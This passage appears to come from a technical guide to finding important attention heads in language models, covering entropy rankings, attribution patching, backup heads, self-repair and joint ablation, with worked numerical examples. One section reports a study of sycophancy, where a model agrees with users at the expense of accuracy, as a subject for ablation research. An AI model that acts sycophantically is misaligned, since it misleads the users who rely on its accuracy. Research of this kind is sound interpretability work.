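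2. For each shortlisted head, draw a control from the heads in the same layer that entropy did not select, without using the same control twice. Repeat the draw 1,000 times. Also draw random heads from the whole model.
3. On the second half, ablate the shortlisted heads and all possible controls one at a time, with both zeros and averages. Compare the average effect of the shortlist with the averages of the control draws.
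4. Ablate the whole shortlist together, and do the same for a smaller number of control sets. The individual effects can't be added up to predict the result.
5. Replace the attention patterns of the shortlisted heads with uniform patterns and then with shuffled ones.
6. Repeat the ablations on a control task that has the same format and that the model can do.

Calculating entropy doesn't require measured effects, so the split serves a different purpose than in Huang's study. Here it keeps researchers from adjusting the positions, the sink screen or the shortlist size until entropy seems to work.

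If the shortlisted heads have larger effects than unselected heads from the same layers, entropy helps to identify important heads within a layer. If their effects are larger only than those of the random heads, entropy may just be selecting the right layers. If their effects are no larger than those of either group, there is no evidence that entropy is a useful guide for that behaviour. Layers where entropy selects more than half the heads have too few unselected heads to use as controls, so they need a separate analysis, such as the rank correlation between entropy and effect within the layer.

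A positive result would still apply only to the shortlist as a whole. To support a claim about one head, researchers would need to show that head's individual effect on the second half of the data, correcting for the number of heads tested. They would also need a patching experiment on prompts that differ in the information the head supposedly carries.

The procedure takes little compute for small models. Huang's full analysis of GPT-2 small took about 200 seconds on one ten-core processor without a GPU. But a researcher who has ablated every head no longer needs entropy to find the ones with large individual effects. The test is most useful for deciding whether to rely on entropy where ablating every head would take too much compute, such as in a larger model of the same family, though the result may not hold there.

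## Finding important heads that an entropy ranking misses

A researcher who chooses heads by entropy can miss important ones in two ways. They may never shortlist a diffuse head, or they may shortlist a sharp head but then reject it because ablating it alone changes almost nothing. Measuring the causal effect of every head finds many of the diffuse heads that matter, but researchers often have to ablate several heads together to detect the importance of a head that has backups.

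### Important heads outside the shortlist

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, studied sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. They gave Google's Gemma-2-9B-it 948 situations that put social pressure on it to agree. A system prompt told the model to play someone who agrees out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict. A neutral persona served as the baseline.

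They examined 96 heads in six layers, using six descriptive metrics that included attention entropy and the length of the head's output. They also ablated each head and measured the change in the model's next-token predictions as a KL divergence, which is zero if the predictions stay the same. Ablating head 7 in layer 30 (L30H7) had an unusually large effect, but the head did not stand out on any of the six metrics. Ablating two other heads in the same layer, which they had expected to matter for approval-seeking and conflict avoidance, had almost no effect.

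The effect size for L30H7 is harder to interpret. Zeroing its output changed the predictions 13 to 23 times as much as replacing the output with its average. Such a high ratio suggests that the average replaces most of what the head contributes, but Jain and colleagues take it to mean that the head carries information about sycophancy that the average can't replace. They give no absolute figure for L30H7, although they describe it as a visible outlier in their map of zero-ablation effects. Zeroing it also disrupted the warm persona 2.34 times as much as the other two personas on average.

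Jain and colleagues plotted the change in each head's entropy between the sycophantic and neutral personas, rather than the entropy itself, so L30H7 could be sharp or diffuse under both. The case shows that a set of descriptive metrics can miss a head that ablation identifies. But it comes from one model and doesn't show how often a ranking by mean entropy would miss such heads.

A more general reason to expect some diffuse heads to matter is that some information is spread across many positions. Suppose a head's output has to indicate whether a review is positive, and each word's value vector contributes 1 in the right direction plus random noise with a standard deviation of 3. A single word would point the wrong way about 37% of the time. If the head attends equally to 100 words with independent noise, the standard deviation falls to 0.3 and the average points the wrong way about 0.04%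 of the time. The head's entropy is 4.6 nats, so it would be near the bottom of most rankings by sharpness.

Counting also requires broad attention. If a head attends equally to $n$ brackets, and its value vectors contribute +1 for each opening bracket and −1 for each closing one, it writes

$$r = \frac{\text{opening} - \text{closing}}{n}.$$

The result is zero exactly when the two numbers match. A head that reads only one bracket could not tell this from the brackets alone. With one extra opening bracket among 101, the output is only about 0.01, so a screen for output length could miss this head as well. Later layers can still use the signal if their weights amplify it. The diffuse heads that mattered when TabPFN had to sum 50 features may work similarly.

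### Screening every head with attribution patching

Attribution patching can score every head, regardless of its entropy. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* checks the method's accuracy in Llama-3.1-70B, which has 5,120 heads. The model had to continue patterns such as AAABAAA, where each letter stands for a word and the answer is B. The corrupted prompts kept the vocabulary and layout but scrambled the pattern.

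Full activation patching replaced a head's output at the last position of a corrupted prompt with the head's average output there over the clean prompts. Attribution patching estimated the effect of this replacement from the gradient of the right answer's probability.

The attribution patching estimates had a correlation of 0.983 with the effects from full patching, and the two methods shared 19 of their top 20 heads. Two random lists of 20 would share 0.08 heads on average. The overlap was 90% for the top 50 and 91% for the top 150. But the rank correlation over all heads, which gives the many small effects as much weight as the few large ones, was only 0.60. Attribution patching was therefore accurate enough to produce a shortlist, but not to rank the remaining heads.

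The researchers also removed heads from the clean prompts, where the intact model scored 71.5%. Removing the 125 heads with the highest patching scores brought accuracy below the chance level of 25%. For comparison, they removed 800 heads whose attention favours the odd one out in a sequence, which is the right answer in five of the eight patterns. Accuracy fell only to 63.5%, whereas removing 800 random heads brought it below 50% in the median run. Many heads therefore attended to a useful word without contributing much to the answer. The researchers did not match the random heads to the selected ones by layer, so depth may explain part of the difference.

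The table shows how many passes each method needs for 200 prompt pairs in a model of this size, if the researcher computes entropy on only the clean prompts.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Attention entropy | 200 | 0 |
| Attribution patching | 400 | 200 |
| Activation patching, one head at a time | 1,024,400 | 0 |

If a backward pass takes as much compute as two forward passes, attribution patching takes about four times as much compute as entropy, and full patching takes about 1,280 times as much as attribution patching. Checking the top 150 heads by full patching would add 30,000 forward passes, or 3% of the number needed to patch every head. In GPT-2 small, patching all 144 heads takes only 28,800 forward passes, so approximating has little benefit.

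The check covers one model and one task, so the accuracy may differ elsewhere. Both methods patched only the last position. A head that acts earlier in the text would get little or no credit from either, so both could miss it and still agree. Computing the estimate at every position avoids this problem and needs no extra passes.

Attribution patching also assumes that the metric changes in proportion to the head's output. This assumption can fail badly when a head works by directing a later head's attention. Suppose the later head gives a name a weight of 0.99, and ablating the earlier head would lower the name's pre-softmax score by 10. The weight would fall to about 0.004, but the gradient at 0.99 is only 0.0099 per unit of score, so the estimated fall is 0.099, a tenth of the true change. Kramár and colleagues' correction for queries and keys addresses this softmax saturation, but a simple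 gradient with respect to the earlier head's output does not.

### Backup heads and self-repair

A head can also get a low score from exact ablation because other components make up for its loss. *Interpretability in the Wild* described an early example in the GPT-2 small circuit that completes sentences like the one about Anna and Tom. Three name mover heads attend to the right name with an average weight of 0.59. To check that they copy names in general, the researchers applied each head's OV side to the vectors of many names. In over 95% of cases, the name was among the output's top five tokens, compared with under 20% for an average head.

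The researchers also found backup name movers, which normally don't move the name to the output but do so after an intervention disables the regular name movers. Ablating the regular heads therefore understates how much they contribute in the intact model. Ablating only a backup would suggest that it does nothing, although the model relies on it when the regular heads are disabled.

Redundancy and self-repair can both produce this result. Two heads are redundant if they supply the same information in the intact model and either is enough. In self-repair, later components change their output in response to the ablation. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when a model recalled facts, ablating one attention layer caused another to compensate. They found the effect even in models trained without dropout, a method that randomly disables parts of a network during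 training and might encourage such backups.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for individual heads on general text. They started from a head's direct effect, the amount its output adds to the right token's logit without passing through later components. They then replaced the output with the head's output on unrelated text and computed

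$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the token's final logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit, and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in many later-layer heads across several model families. The repair was usually incomplete, so ablation still had a small effect on average. It also varied widely from token to token, and sometimes the model did better after the ablation. For one head in Pythia-410M, the direct effect was often substantial but was not clearly related to the change in the logit. No fixed correction, such as doubling every ablation effect, would recover the original contributions.

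Some self-repair doesn't involve any backup head. Before computing logits, the model divides the residual stream by a factor proportional to its length. If ablating a head shortens the stream, the division makes everything else in it count for more. Let $S$ be the factor before ablation and $S'$ the factor after it. If no later component changes, then

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

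Suppose the logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is 0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this mechanism may account for about 30% of the self-repair of direct effects. They trace another part to MLP neurons that normally cancel some of what earlier components write, but cancel less after the head is removed.

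Zero ablation can make the scaling problem worse. Zeroing one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M sometimes raised the right token's logit on texts where the head had been adding to it. Only the change in scale could have compensated for the loss of that head's contribution.

Before rejecting a sharp head, a researcher should therefore compare its direct effect with its ablation effect. A large direct effect and a small ablation effect suggest self-repair. The researcher can remove this compensation by repeating the ablation while holding all later components, including the final scaling, at their original values. But this measures only what the head writes directly to the logits, so it can't show whether a head matters through its effect on other heads.

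### Ablating heads together

Let $L(S)$ be the drop in the metric after ablating a set of heads $S$. For heads $A$ and $B$, the interaction is

$$I(A,B) = L(\{A,B\}) - L(\{A\}) - L(\{B\}).$$

If ablating a name mover alone lowers the logit difference by 0.2, ablating its backup alone has no effect, and ablating both lowers it by 1.5, the interaction is 1.3. We would expect backups to produce a positive interaction, although heads that combine their outputs in other ways can also produce one.

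Jain and colleagues divided the KL divergence from ablating a pair of heads by the sum of the divergences from ablating each head separately. If two heads back each other up, ablating both should do more damage than the sum of their separate effects, yet the paper describes pairs with a ratio well below 1 as backups. In one such pair, the joint effect was 0.004 and the separate effects added up to 0.019. At least one of the heads must have had an effect of 0.0095 or more on its own, so ablating both did less damage than ablating that head alone. Effects that partly cancel out would explain this better than a backup relationship.

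Even the pairs with ratios above 1 may not interact. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change in the logits. Two heads that don't interact would therefore have a ratio of 2 if they shifted the logits by the same amount in the same direction, and 0 if they shifted them by the same amount in opposite directions. The reported ratios for pairs range from 0.16 to 1.74, so all of them are possible without any interaction. A logit difference is easier to interpret because independent effects on it roughly add up.

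Testing every pair is impractical in a large model. Kadir, Hossain and colleagues used a greedy search instead in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026). They gave five Qwen and Gemma models a record containing a website's domain name and IP address, and asked for one of the two.

1. Ablate every head alone and keep the 30 with the largest effects as candidates.
2. Select the candidate with the largest effect and leave it ablated.
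3. Ablate each remaining candidate as well, and select the one that causes the largest additional drop.
4. Repeat step 3 until the additional drop is below 5% of the first head's effect, or until there are ten heads.

Each new head's score depends on which heads are already ablated, so the score can reflect a backup head's contribution once the head it compensates for has been ablated. With 120 prompts, ten rounds take 30,600 forward passes after the initial screen.

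Kadir and colleagues compared the heads selected by the greedy search with 20 heads chosen by patching them one at a time. The two lists shared only three to five heads in each model, but ablating either one did similar damage. Both methods chose from the 50 heads with the largest single-head effects, and the greedy search considered only 30 of those. If the patching list were a random 20 of the 50, ten heads drawn at random from the 30 would share four with it on average. The observed overlap is therefore about what chance would produce, given that both methods started from the same ranking.

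Starting from the same 30 candidates also means the search couldn't find a backup head with no effect of its own, because such a head would never be among them. Adding sharp heads and heads with large direct effects to the pool would help, whatever their single-head scores.

Denoising can reveal redundant heads, because either of two such heads can restore the behaviour. In Qwen3-8B, Kadir and colleagues took one head's output from a prompt that asked for the address or domain and inserted it into a prompt with the same record but a different question. This raised the log-probability of the retrieval answer by 1.22 nats, compared with 0.06 for a random head. Replacing the head's output in the original prompt had no measurable effect.

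Redundancy would explain this result, but so would the metric's insensitivity. The intact model's log-probability for the right answer was about −0.0001, which corresponds to a margin of about 9.2 logits if there is one main competitor. Halving that margin would lower the log-probability by only 0.01 nats. Measuring the margin directly would show whether the head is dispensable.

A small informal experiment from 2026 points the same way. Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat had to name the missing fruit from a list of four. Removing all 16 heads in layer 12 left 92.6% of the margin for the right answer on the clean prompt. On a corrupted prompt, where one changed word made a different fruit correct, the same removal reduced the margin to almost nothing. Copying the layer's attention output from the clean run into the corrupted one moved the margin 80% of the way to its clean value. The experiment used only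 one pair of prompts, and without the layer the model may have favoured the first fruit for some other reason. It illustrates how a component can look expendable on one input and essential on another, but it is not strong evidence of redundancy.

A researcher can search beyond a pool of 30 heads by scoring every head again after each selection. With 120 prompts, ten rounds of ablation over Qwen3-8B's 1,152 heads would take about 1.4 million forward passes. Ten rounds of attribution patching with the selected heads held ablated would take 2,400 forward and 1,200 backward passes with 120 prompt pairs. The researcher could then confirm the leading candidates by ablation.

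Neither version works if two heads are fully redundant, because ablating either one alone has no effect and the first step gives both a score of zero. Attention patterns can suggest which heads to ablate together. If five sharp heads attend to the same name from the same position, a researcher can ablate all five and compare the damage with that from ablating five other heads in the same layers. If the group matters, restoring its heads one at a time shows which are enough on their own.
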